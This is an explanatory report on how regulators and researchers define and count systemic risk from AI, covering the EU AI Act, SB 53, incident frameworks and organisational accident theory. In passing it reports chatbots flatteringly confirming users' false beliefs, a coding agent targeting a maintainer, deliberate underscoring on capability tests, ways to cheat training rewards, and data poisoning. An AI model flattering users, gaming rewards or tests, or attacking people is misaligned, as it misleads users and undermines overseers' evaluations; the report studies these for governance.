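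For each of the four risks, a company must define *systemic risk tiers*, which are measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities. For cyber offence, a company might set one tier at finding flaws in small programs and a higher one at breaking into a well-defended corporate network without human help. It must describe the safeguards needed at each tier and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached. Then it decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin in case its tests have underestimated the model or users get around the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must reduce it before proceeding, which can mean delaying, restricting or withdrawing the model.

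The tiers rank models by their abilities. A model in a high tier could contribute to a serious attack, but the tier does not measure how many people such an attack would harm. The Code also lets each company define its own tiers, so one provider's "tier 3" model may not be as dangerous as another's.

### Measuring capability directly

The amount of computation used to train a model is at best a rough guide to what it can do, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same computation. The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, therefore commissioned studies from 15 outside experts on other ways to classify models. The studies give the experts' views and do not bind the Commission.

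Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose comparing models by their benchmark results. Their suggested tests include MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science), the hardest problems in MATH (mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Scores on such tests tend to rise and fall together. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, weights and adds them to give the combined score that best captures the differences between models. The regulator would then choose a reference model, and any model with an equal or higher combined score would count as having high-impact capabilities.

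Suppose, for simplicity, that four tests carry equal weight and that the reference model averages 70 per cent. A new model that scores 90, 60, 65 and 85 averages 75, so it qualifies even though two of its scores are below 70. The outcome depends heavily on which model serves as the reference. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the authority because it involves law, policy and attitudes to risk as well as statistics. They propose updating the method every six months and having a group of experts oversee the selection of tests. They also discuss how to stop providers from deliberately scoring badly to escape the extra duties.

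A high score does not show that a model is dangerous. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) notes that a model with unremarkable general scores could still be good at helping someone attack a computer network. He recommends combining capability tests with safety benchmarks, which check directly for harmful outputs and behaviour. To limit the cost, only models above a capability threshold, or meant for high-risk fields, would undergo the more expensive safety tests. The plan's weakness is the state of those tests. Vanschoren cites a survey listing 144 safety evaluations, but he warns that many are narrow and that questions written by AI models can be unreliable. Tests for cyberattacks are fairly mature, while those for harmful manipulation are at an early stage, even though the Code requires every signatory to assess both.

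### Reach, deaths and dollars in other laws

The EU had already used the term in its Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online platforms and search engines. A service has duties concerning systemic risk if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The law does not define systemic risk. Instead, as Hacker and colleagues explain, it lists four groups of risks that these services must assess:

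- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security;
- negative effects connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

Hacker and colleagues think this older law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. It does not require an effect on the market, and a platform stays covered as long as it keeps its users, even if its technology is old. But the law is vague, and other critics, whose work they review, warn that an open-ended list without a core definition allows political pressure and negotiation with the platforms to determine what the term means.

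California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, addresses "catastrophic risk" and defines it with much firmer numbers than European law uses for systemic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or the equivalent of a serious crime, such as murder or theft. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual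 revenue above $500 million.

| | EU AI Act | Digital Services Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Very large platforms and search engines | Developers of very large models |
| Main threshold for coverage | 10²⁵ training operations (a presumption) | 45 million monthly users in the EU | 10²⁶ training operations |
| How the law describes the risk | A general definition | A list of four groups | A definition with numbers and specified causes |
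| Minimum harm | "Significant impact", with no figure | None stated | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Biased hiring by every employer | Only if advanced models make it significantly worse | Only where a very large platform is involved | Not covered |

"Catastrophic" in SB 53 means something far smaller than in the academic literature, where Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest the death of a tenth of humanity as a marker. The California definition is easier to apply after an event, because investigators can count the dead and value the property. But it covers only single incidents, so it excludes harm that builds up through many small decisions, such as a thousand separate deaths from bad medical advice over several years.

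### What the research literature counts as systemic

Uuk and colleagues started from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk and asked which risks academic writers connect with it. They searched three databases for work that mentioned AI together with phrases such as "systemic risk", "societal harm" or "existential risk". Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts of 1,781 documents, settled disagreements by discussion, and kept 86 for analysis. From these they drew 13 categories of risk and 50 sources, or contributing factors, including opaque models, unclear responsibility and harms that people find hard to notice.

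The 13 categories are control, democracy, discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. The four risks that the Code makes compulsory most closely match control, warfare, security and information. Most of the others, including discrimination and the environment, appear in the Code only as examples that companies should consider.

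A review of this kind can show that researchers use "systemic risk" for far more than the Code's four dangers, and it can help a regulator notice a topic that a draft has left out. It cannot show that any of the risks is real or likely. Uuk and colleagues say that they did not judge plausibility, and they list the categories alphabetically to avoid ranking them. Ten papers may repeat the same speculation, so the number of papers on a risk does not show how likely it is. The results also depend on the search terms, which could have missed a study of biased hiring that never used a phrase like "societal harm". The review left out work in languages other than English.

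The categories also differ in kind. "Discrimination" describes a harm, "governance" describes the failure of a safeguard, and "irreversible change" describes a property that any of the other harms might have. The number of categories is therefore a poor guide to how many separate dangers exist. Systemic risks from AI seem to rarely have a single source and to accumulate gradually. If so, SB 53's single-incident rule excludes much of what the literature covers.

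### Is the category too vague, too narrow or both?

Carey's main criticism is that "systemic risk" in the AI Act is a placeholder for uncertainty. Lawmakers added the term late, when they did not know what harm the new models might do, and it made the problem look more settled than it was. The training threshold does not specify which harms the law is meant to prevent, and the definition of high-impact capabilities depends on what the best models can do at the time. A law based on unsettled science can entrench a mistake, and Carey compares the Act with an EU rule on the mesh size of fishing nets, which was meant to protect fish stocks by letting small fish escape. Scientists later questioned whether catching the large fish was wise, since they were the most likely to breed more large fish.

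Carey also objects that the Act leaves much of the decision about what counts as systemic risk to the companies that create that risk. They helped draft the Code, and they have the expertise to steer it towards risks that are easy to quantify.

The final Code addresses part of Carey's criticism of the drafts by describing four dangers in enough detail for a company to test for them. The objection about delegation still has force, because each company sets its own risk tiers and makes the first judgement of what is acceptable. The AI Office sees the results but has no common scale for comparing them.

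Carey also distinguishes a model from a system, which is the finished product that people use. The duties on systemic risk fall on the model's provider. A firm that builds a product on the model has only some transparency duties, unless the product belongs to the Act's separate "high-risk" class. That class includes recruitment software, so its rules will cover the hiring tool, but only from December 2027. Even then, checking each tool separately may not reveal that a thousand employers are turning away the same people.

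Hacker and colleagues make the related criticism that the Act treats systemic risk as a property of single models, whereas banking researchers study the links between institutions. Suppose ten investment firms use ten models, all trained on similar data and all well below the training threshold, and all ten firms sell the same shares on the same morning. Testing any one of the models might reveal nothing wrong. The Code asks companies to consider how their models interact or collude with other AI systems, but only companies whose own models are in the systemic-risk category have to do so.

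The gap is similar when a model is part of a large platform. Hacker and colleagues cite the case of Grok, a chatbot that produced sexual images of people without their consent at scale on the social network X. Under the AI Act's preamble, very large platforms that comply with the Digital Services Act are presumed to meet the corresponding AI duties unless significant new risks emerge. Hacker and colleagues argue that regulators should assess the model and the platform together, because recommendation algorithms can spread a harmful output to millions of people.

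The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter argue for a narrow category. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they say they wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In their view, the core of the Act's definition is that a risk must be specific to frontier capabilities. They warn that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and urge the Commission to raise it, add capability tests or give providers a quick way to contest the classification.

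The workload partly supports their case. The Code calls for outside evaluators in most cases and suggests at least 20 working days for most tests of a single risk. A small company with an ordinary model could spend a great deal to show that the model cannot help build a weapon. The AI Office would have to read the reports, and the chairs thought that its safety unit needed to grow to 100 people even for the few providers they had in mind.

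The EU also has other tools for harm from less advanced models. Hacker and colleagues give "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people, as an example of severe harm from models well behind the frontier. The 2026 amendments banned AI systems intended to make such images, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making them, instead of extending the systemic-risk category to cover the practice. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. A ban works for a practice that lawmakers can name and describe, but it would be much harder to ban ten ordinary models from making the same mistake at once.

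Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may reserve the heaviest duties for a few companies, to spare small firms or to focus enforcement where it matters most. They object to building that limit into the definition of systemic risk, because harm from an older model then does not count as systemic however far it spreads. They would define the risk by its effects on society and specify separately which providers must do the costly assessments. The chairs' 5 to 15 providers could keep the same duties under such a law.

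## Harm to individual users and how it adds up

Hacker and colleagues propose defining systemic risk by its effects on society, which only works if somebody can measure those effects. Much of the harm from AI happens to one person at a time, for example through a fake nude image or a conversation that reinforces a delusion. Most such cases are too small for a regulator to act on, and it is often unclear whether AI caused the harm.

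### Recording harm to one person

A useful incident record covers the type of harm, how severe it was and what part AI played in causing it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the classification schemes that incident databases use. One scheme separates tangible harm, meaning observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. Another classifies technical causes and marks each as "known" or "potential", depending on how firm the evidence is. The public AI Incident Database hosts several schemes because reasonable people may classify the same event differently, but nobody has applied any of them to all its entries.

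Sometimes AI's role in a harm is obvious. In The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), Maddie, a 23-year-old student, describes finding on New Year's Day that two strangers had used the chatbot Grok to alter a photograph of her with her boyfriend at a bar. The first had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and the second had it replace the bikini with dental floss. The type of harm is clear and Grok's role is "known", but severity is harder to grade because she suffered no injury or financial loss.

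Cause is much harder to establish when the harm is psychological. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are spying on him, the chatbot agrees, and a month later he is in hospital with psychosis. The transcript may not show whether he already held the belief or had stopped taking medication, and it cannot show whether he would have fallen ill without the chatbot. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this question cannot be answered for a single interaction.

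### From a small percentage to a large number

A harm that is rare among users can still affect a great many people, because the number affected is the share of users multiplied by the number of users. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the share of weekly users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania at around 0.07 per cent. OpenAI did not convert this into a number of people, but Raicu, in *About chatbot psychosis*, notes that its chief executive had recently spoken of 800 million weekly users. That gives 0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people, which Gomez and colleagues put at roughly 500,000. (They include suicidal thoughts in this figure. OpenAI counts explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent separately, at 0.15 per cent of weekly users, or 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so one cannot simply add them.)

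The estimate is sensitive to small errors, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 500 in every million users really show such signs, and a detector finds 450 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It would flag about 1,450 people, fewer than a third of them correctly. Halving the false alarm rate would reduce the total to about 950, even though the number of users showing signs had not changed.

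Even a perfect count of users with symptoms would not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so any very large group of users will include people who have them. To find an effect, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who do not use the product. If 0.05 per cent of the comparison group showed the same signs in a given week, the excess among users would be 0.02 percentage points, or 160,000 people, while at 0.07 per cent there would be no excess. An excess could also arise because people in distress turn to chatbots for company.

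The figure matters even if ChatGPT caused none of these symptoms, because one company's product is replying to about half a million people in a possible crisis every week. In an automated test by OpenAI on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about mental health, its updated GPT-5 model was rated 92 per cent compliant with the behaviour the company wanted, up from 27 per cent for the previous version. The clinicians who judged replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so it is uncertain what counts as a good reply.

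### What a chatbot might do to its users

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied the influence of Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, where several of them work. They call people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to have one of these effects. A chatbot that confirms a delusion has severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Users also risk harm when they hand their moral judgements to the chatbot or let it script their messages to a partner.

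The researchers analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant material, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check against human ratings, over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a "severe" rating counts as agreement when the person chose "moderate".

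Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. The most common mechanism was flattering agreement with what users already believed, and outright invention was rare. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent, compared with under 1 per cent for software development.

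The 0.076 per cent cannot be compared with OpenAI's 0.07 per cent, because OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which the chatbot might mislead. The unit alone makes a large difference, since OpenAI's own figure fell to 0.01 per cent when it counted messages instead of people.

Some conversations contained evidence of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018 per cent they appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then came back to say "it wasn't me". This is better evidence of cause than a count of symptoms, because the users themselves connected the act with the advice. But most of those who had adopted false beliefs still held them, and users rated such conversations more favourably than average, so people in this position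 are unlikely to complain.

To study the trend, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. Better models could also raise the share by reducing complaints about simple mistakes. For example, users might rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 50 are potentially disempowering and 500 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model cuts those complaints to 100, the potentially disempowering share rises from 5 per cent (50 of 1,000) to 8.3 per cent (50 of 600), although the number of such conversations stays the same. A shift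 towards riskier topics cannot be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose within those topics. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any one cause. They also had no comparison group that could show whether Claude made its users' beliefs less accurate than they would otherwise have been.

### One incident or three million images?

The cause is clear in the case of Grok's images, but counting them is difficult. Gomez and colleagues report a peak of about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) attributes this number to the researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January 2026. The number is therefore an hourly average over those 24 hours, which gives a total of about 160,000 images.

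Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports a higher estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit organisation. The Center examined a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the results to the 4.6 million that Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that 3 million were sexualised, including 23,000 images of children. That is an average of more than 11,000 an hour, well above the supposed peak of 6,700. The two counts used different samples and definitions, so neither gives a firm maximum.

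The OECD's online monitor of AI incidents has at least two entries for these events, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* and *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images*, both dated 23 January 2026. The case could count as one incident, two entries or three million images. None of these is the number of victims, since one person can appear in many images, as Maddie did in two. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs, or a harm that one model spreads across many people, should count as one incident or many.

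The choice affects the response as well as the statistics. Maddie and her friends reported the images of her to X and never received an answer. Removing those images would not have stopped Grok from making others. That required a change to the product. X restricted the feature on 14 January, but Engadget reports that the separate Grok app still undressed people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that large platforms' duty to assess systemic risks under the Act should have helped to prevent the scandal, and asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of the ones it has.

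### Which incidents would raise the alarm?

Gomez and colleagues tested whether a set of reporting rules would catch the incidents that matter. They started with 27 possible criteria from AI regulation and from fields such as public health and finance, and reduced them to eight, which an assessor works through in order:

1. Was AI a causal factor, and how certain is this?
2. Does the law exclude the field, as it often does for military uses?
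3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights (the learned values that make it work), or did the developer lose control? Any of these triggers escalation at once, even if no harm has occurred.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. Has a recognised type of harm occurred, and is it at level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
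6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The result is "escalate" if an incident needs international coordination, "alert" if sharing information or offering support is enough, and "discard" if it needs no international response. The team applied the criteria to ten cases and asked at which step each would have raised the alarm, and on what evidence. They then varied the facts to see when the result would change.

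| Case | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage | State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Grok images | Thousands of users made non-consensual sexual images | Escalate |
| Psychological harm | Many chatbot users showed signs of crisis, with reports of hospitalisations and deaths | Escalate |
| Influence campaigns | Russian military intelligence funded AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
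| Poisoned training data | A network of over 280 websites planted Russian propaganda for chatbots to learn | Escalate |
| Exposed database | Researchers reached 1.5 million access tokens on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert |
| Hostile agent | A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot | Indian authorities stopped a plot in which nobody confirmed that AI had helped | Discard |
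| Military targeting | Israeli forces reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| School shooting | OpenAI alledgedly failed to alert authorities to a user's violent conversations | Discard |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as the espionage case, which met the third criterion immediately. The exposed database had done little harm but could have done a great deal, so it met the near-miss criterion. The first criterion excluded the shooting case because AI could have provided a warning but was not among the causes.

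The Grok images and the psychological harm would have failed the assessment if each image or conversation had been judged alone. Gomez and colleagues rated a single Grok image at level 2 or 3, too low to escalate, but the fourth criterion allowed them to judge millions of images together. They argue that existing AI laws, such as California's SB 53, which has a single-incident rule, miss harm that accumulates because they don't assess incidents together.

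Their framework did not fully solve the problem. They write that grouping raised both cases to the required severity, but also that neither reached level 4 in any one category of harm. Each scored level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no rule for combining them. The fifth criterion, applied strictly, would have excluded both cases. They also note that severity scales ignore who is affected, although agreeing with a delusion is more dangerous when the user already has psychosis. The test covers only ten cases, and they accept that other assessors might judge some of them differently. It can expose gaps in a set of rules, but it cannot show what share of real incidents the rules would cover.

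### Grouping incidents that share a cause

EU financial regulation already requires firms to group related computer failures. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), smaller failures at a bank or other financial firm count as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Most firms must check for such recurring failures every month.

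A software fault in a bank's payment app might lock out 40,000 of its two million users in January, 35,000 others in March and 30,000 others in May. No single failure passes the threshold of 100,000 clients, but together they affect 105,000. If the app is a critical service and the failures also meet a second threshold, such as lasting more than 24 hours, the bank has to report them as a major incident. Springlex's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024) reproduces an EU rule that applies almost the same test to cybersecurity incidents outside finance.

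The method would suit the Grok case, because one feature of one product made all the images. It would work less well for the hiring model, whose errors are scattered across a thousand employers' records. Psychological harm poses a more basic problem, because grouping half a million distressed users as victims of one cause assumes that their distress has a single cause, which OpenAI's figures do not establish.

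### Acting when the rate changes

Gomez and colleagues call psychological harm from chatbots a *standing condition*, a continuing harm of low severity across a large population, with no clear start, end or single event. Reporting rules fit such harm badly, because if its presence alone triggers an alert, the alert is permanent, and otherwise no alert is ever raised. They propose monitoring the rate of harm and acting when it exceeds an agreed tolerance. Financial firms already do this with fraud, which they cannot eliminate, by escalating when losses exceed a set level. Similarly, the Bank of England requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

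For chatbots, companies would first have to agree on categories of harm, then continuously measure how often each occurs and set tolerances. If the normal rate of possible psychosis or mania were 0.07 per cent of weekly users and the tolerance 0.09 per cent, a rise to 0.10 per cent would trigger an investigation. With 800 million weekly users, that rise would mean 240,000 more people a week. The investigation could begin before anyone knew the cause, and the timing of the rise might help investigators find it, for instance if the rate jumped just after a model update.

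A tolerance based only on change treats the existing level of harm as normal. The rate could stay at 0.07 per cent for years without triggering an alarm, even if the number of users and the number of people in distress both doubled. A limit on the total number of people affected would address this. Gomez and colleagues add that the companies hold most of the data and have the least incentive to report it, and that without common standards each company would set its own baseline.

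### Finding patterns in individual reports

Reports from the public are evidence that companies do not control. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives an informal example from April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o led ChatGPT to endorse conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medication. Users complained on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But social media tends to draw attention to problems that are widespread and make entertaining posts, so a flaw that affects a small group may never attract attention. Dai and colleagues know of no public system in mainstream use that collects and combines individual reports about a particular AI product.

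*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical test for systems that collect individual reports of harm. The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who uses the product or is subject to its decisions. Suppose people with career breaks make up 20 per cent of qualified job applicants but submit 35 per cent of the complaints about wrongful rejection. They are over-represented by a factor of 35 ÷ 20 = 1.75, which may be partly because they complain more readily. If they submit at most 1.25 times as many complaints per wrongful rejection as applicants in general, their rate of wrongful rejection must be at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

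The test runs again each time a report arrives, which creates many chances for a false alarm. One version limits this risk by treating the reports as a series of bets. Each group starts with an imaginary stake of 1, placed on that group being over-represented. The stake grows when a report comes from that group and shrinks when it does not. With 29 groups and a 10 per cent limit on the chance of ever flagging any group wrongly, the test flags a group once its stake reaches 290 (29 ÷ 0.1).

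Dai and colleagues tried this on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, before published studies had confirmed that young men were the worst affected. However, the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. They also simulated complaints from 183,000 people who had been refused a mortgage by three large lenders. The betting test usually found groups whose risk really was higher, but it sometimes needed thousands of reports. A faster version did badly in one simulation, in which the applicants with the weakest finances complained most. The first group it flagged had, on average, only 1.05 times the normal risk.

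The method depends on knowing the makeup of the whole population, and on an assumption about how readily each group complains that the reports alone cannot confirm. It also detects only differences between groups. If a chatbot harmed all its users equally, no group would stand out, although monitoring the overall rate could still reveal the problem. The method works better for biased hiring, where applicants can report a rejection without knowing the reason, than for chatbots that confirm users' delusions, because those users may see nothing to report.

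## Failures inside organisations

User reports reveal a fault in an AI product only after release. Whether a fault gets that far depends largely on the organisations that build, test and deploy the product. "Organisational risk" can mean harm to an organisation, such as lost money, an outage or legal liability, which is how NIST treats it. It can also mean accidents that an organisation causes through the way it works, which may harm outsiders. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses the term in this second sense, and one of its examples is a developer that leaks a dangerous model by mistake.

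Harm to an outsider can also harm the organisation if the law holds it liable. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about 800 Canadian dollars because the airline's chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares.

A single failure can directly harm both an organisation and the market around it. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its software was ordinary code rather than AI, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order documents the failure unusually well. A technician had copied new trading software to seven of eight servers and missed the last. That server still held a function the firm had stopped using in 2003, and a setting reused by the new software switched it back on. The server sent out millions of unwanted orders, which moved the share prices of dozens of other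 companies. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but nobody acted on them. Staff trying to stop the losses then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly.

### Why organisations have accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will produce accidents however well people run them. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see, so a few small faults can combine into something nobody has trained for. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last with little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone understands it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a timetabling error can usually wait a few days.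 A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

Perrow doubted that better management could solve the problem, because complex interactions and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management. Staff who face an unfamiliar combination of faults need freedom to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling leaves no time for this and requires them to follow drilled orders at once. Extra safety devices add more parts that can interact. He therefore recommended redesigning the most dangerous systems or giving them up. Knight's staff faced this conflict when the firm was losing about $10 million a minute and they had to act before they understood the fault.

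In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason distinguishes active failures, the mistakes and violations of people doing the work, from latent conditions, weaknesses that managers and designers create and that may go unnoticed for years before an accident. Organisations protect themselves with layers of defence, such as alarms, procedures and inspections. Every layer has gaps, and an accident happens when the gaps in every layer line up.

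The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 with the loss of 193 lives because it had sailed with its bow doors open. The crewman who should have closed them was asleep, which was an active failure. The latent condition was that the captain could not see from the bridge whether the doors were shut, and managers had dismissed requests for an indicator light. Punishing the crewman would not have fixed that. At Knight, the latent conditions were the abandoned code and the lack of a rule that a second person must check each installation. (Jens Rasmussen and Nancy Leveson extended this kind of analysis from workers and managers up to regulators and governments.)

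A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, asked why some organisations that do hazardous work have so few accidents. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. They found that when the pace rises on a carrier, decisions pass from the formal hierarchy to whoever knows most about the problem. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews train constantly and treat small errors as signs of larger trouble. Researchers in the high-reliability school, which grew out of this work, reject Perrow's dilemma. They argue that a well-trained crew can follow strict routines in normal conditions and improvise when something unexpected happens. They would have advised Knight to find out what the 97 emails meant before trading began.

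### What the evidence supports

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared Perrow's theory with the high-reliability view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose US nuclear weapons as a case that high-reliability theory should have fitted well, because the crews were disciplined, money was ample and there had been no accidental nuclear explosion. He found many near misses in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

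Sagan concluded that such cases supported Perrow, because safety devices had interacted to create danger. A defender of the high-reliability school could reply that somebody did stop the planes. But the school's founders chose to study organisations with good records, so they could not show that organisations with bad records lacked the same habits.

Medicine offers better-controlled evidence on whether changes in practice prevent harm, though mostly for ordinary errors rather than the rare combinations of failures that concerned Perrow. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals around the world, and deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients. Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that deaths fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent in 101 Ontario hospitals that had adopted checklists, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible reason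 is that some Ontario teams filled in the checklist without changing how they worked.

Researchers would have to score organisations before any accident happened in order to choose between the theories. If the high-reliability school is right, plants of the same design should have very different accident rates depending on their practices, and the best should have almost none. If Perrow is right, even the best-run plants of a complex, tightly coupled design should still have serious accidents, and more than equally well-run plants of a simpler design. Reason's theory would gain support if the latent conditions that inspectors found in advance predicted where accidents later happened. Finding such conditions after an accident is weak evidence, because every organisation has some.

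Serious accidents are so rare that it is hard to tell from accident records whether good practice reduces them. If good practice halved the rate from one accident per 1,000 plant-years to one per 2,000, researchers who followed 200 well-run plants and 200 ordinary ones for ten years would expect one accident in the first group and two in the second. The ordinary plants would still have a 14 per cent chance of no accidents (e⁻²), compared with 37 per cent for the well-run ones (e⁻¹). A decade without accidents is therefore weak evidence that a plant is well run, and an AI company a few years old has an even shorter record.

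### Measuring safety inside an organisation

Because accidents are so rare, most measures cover people, practices or smaller losses. In safety-culture surveys, staff rate how far they agree that, for example, they can question a senior colleague's decision, and employers compare average scores between teams or years. These surveys can reveal fear of speaking up but not dangers that nobody has noticed, and staff who all wrongly believe their organisation is safe will give high scores. Counting reported errors does not necessarily solve this problem. Amy Edmondson (1996) found that hospital units with better leadership recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses there felt safer reporting them.

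Audits compare what an organisation does with what it says it does. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts audit the whole of an AI company, including its safety decisions, its information security and the models it uses only internally. They argue that testing a model in isolation can mislead, because the risk also depends on the computers it runs on and the people who govern it. They define four assurance levels. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at level 4 they could rule out any significant deception. They recommend level 1, the best of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

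Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold. They also want auditors to set their own criteria, partly because an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own policy will miss any danger the policy leaves out.

Published ratings cover more companies in less depth. For the summer 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asked a panel of experts to grade seven developers using 33 indicators. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The panel worked from public information and companies' answers to a questionnaire. The amount of public information is growing, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Because a framework describes what a company plans to do, a grade based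 on it may reflect how well the company writes.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models by reward, for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments, including broken tasks and ways to earn the reward by cheating. In some cases, automated monitors had flagged a faulty environment and human reviewers had dismissed the warning as a false alarm. No outside rating could have taken these problems into account before the company published them, and a company that discloses less could receive a better rating than it deserves.

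For deployers, banks have the most developed records. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from failed or inadequate processes, people and systems, or from external events. Under its standard, large banks collect ten years of losses and multiply the annual average by 15 to get one of the figures that can determine how much capital they must hold. A single loss of €100 million raises the ten-year average by €10 million and this figure by €150 million. (National regulators may choose to leave past losses out of the calculation.)

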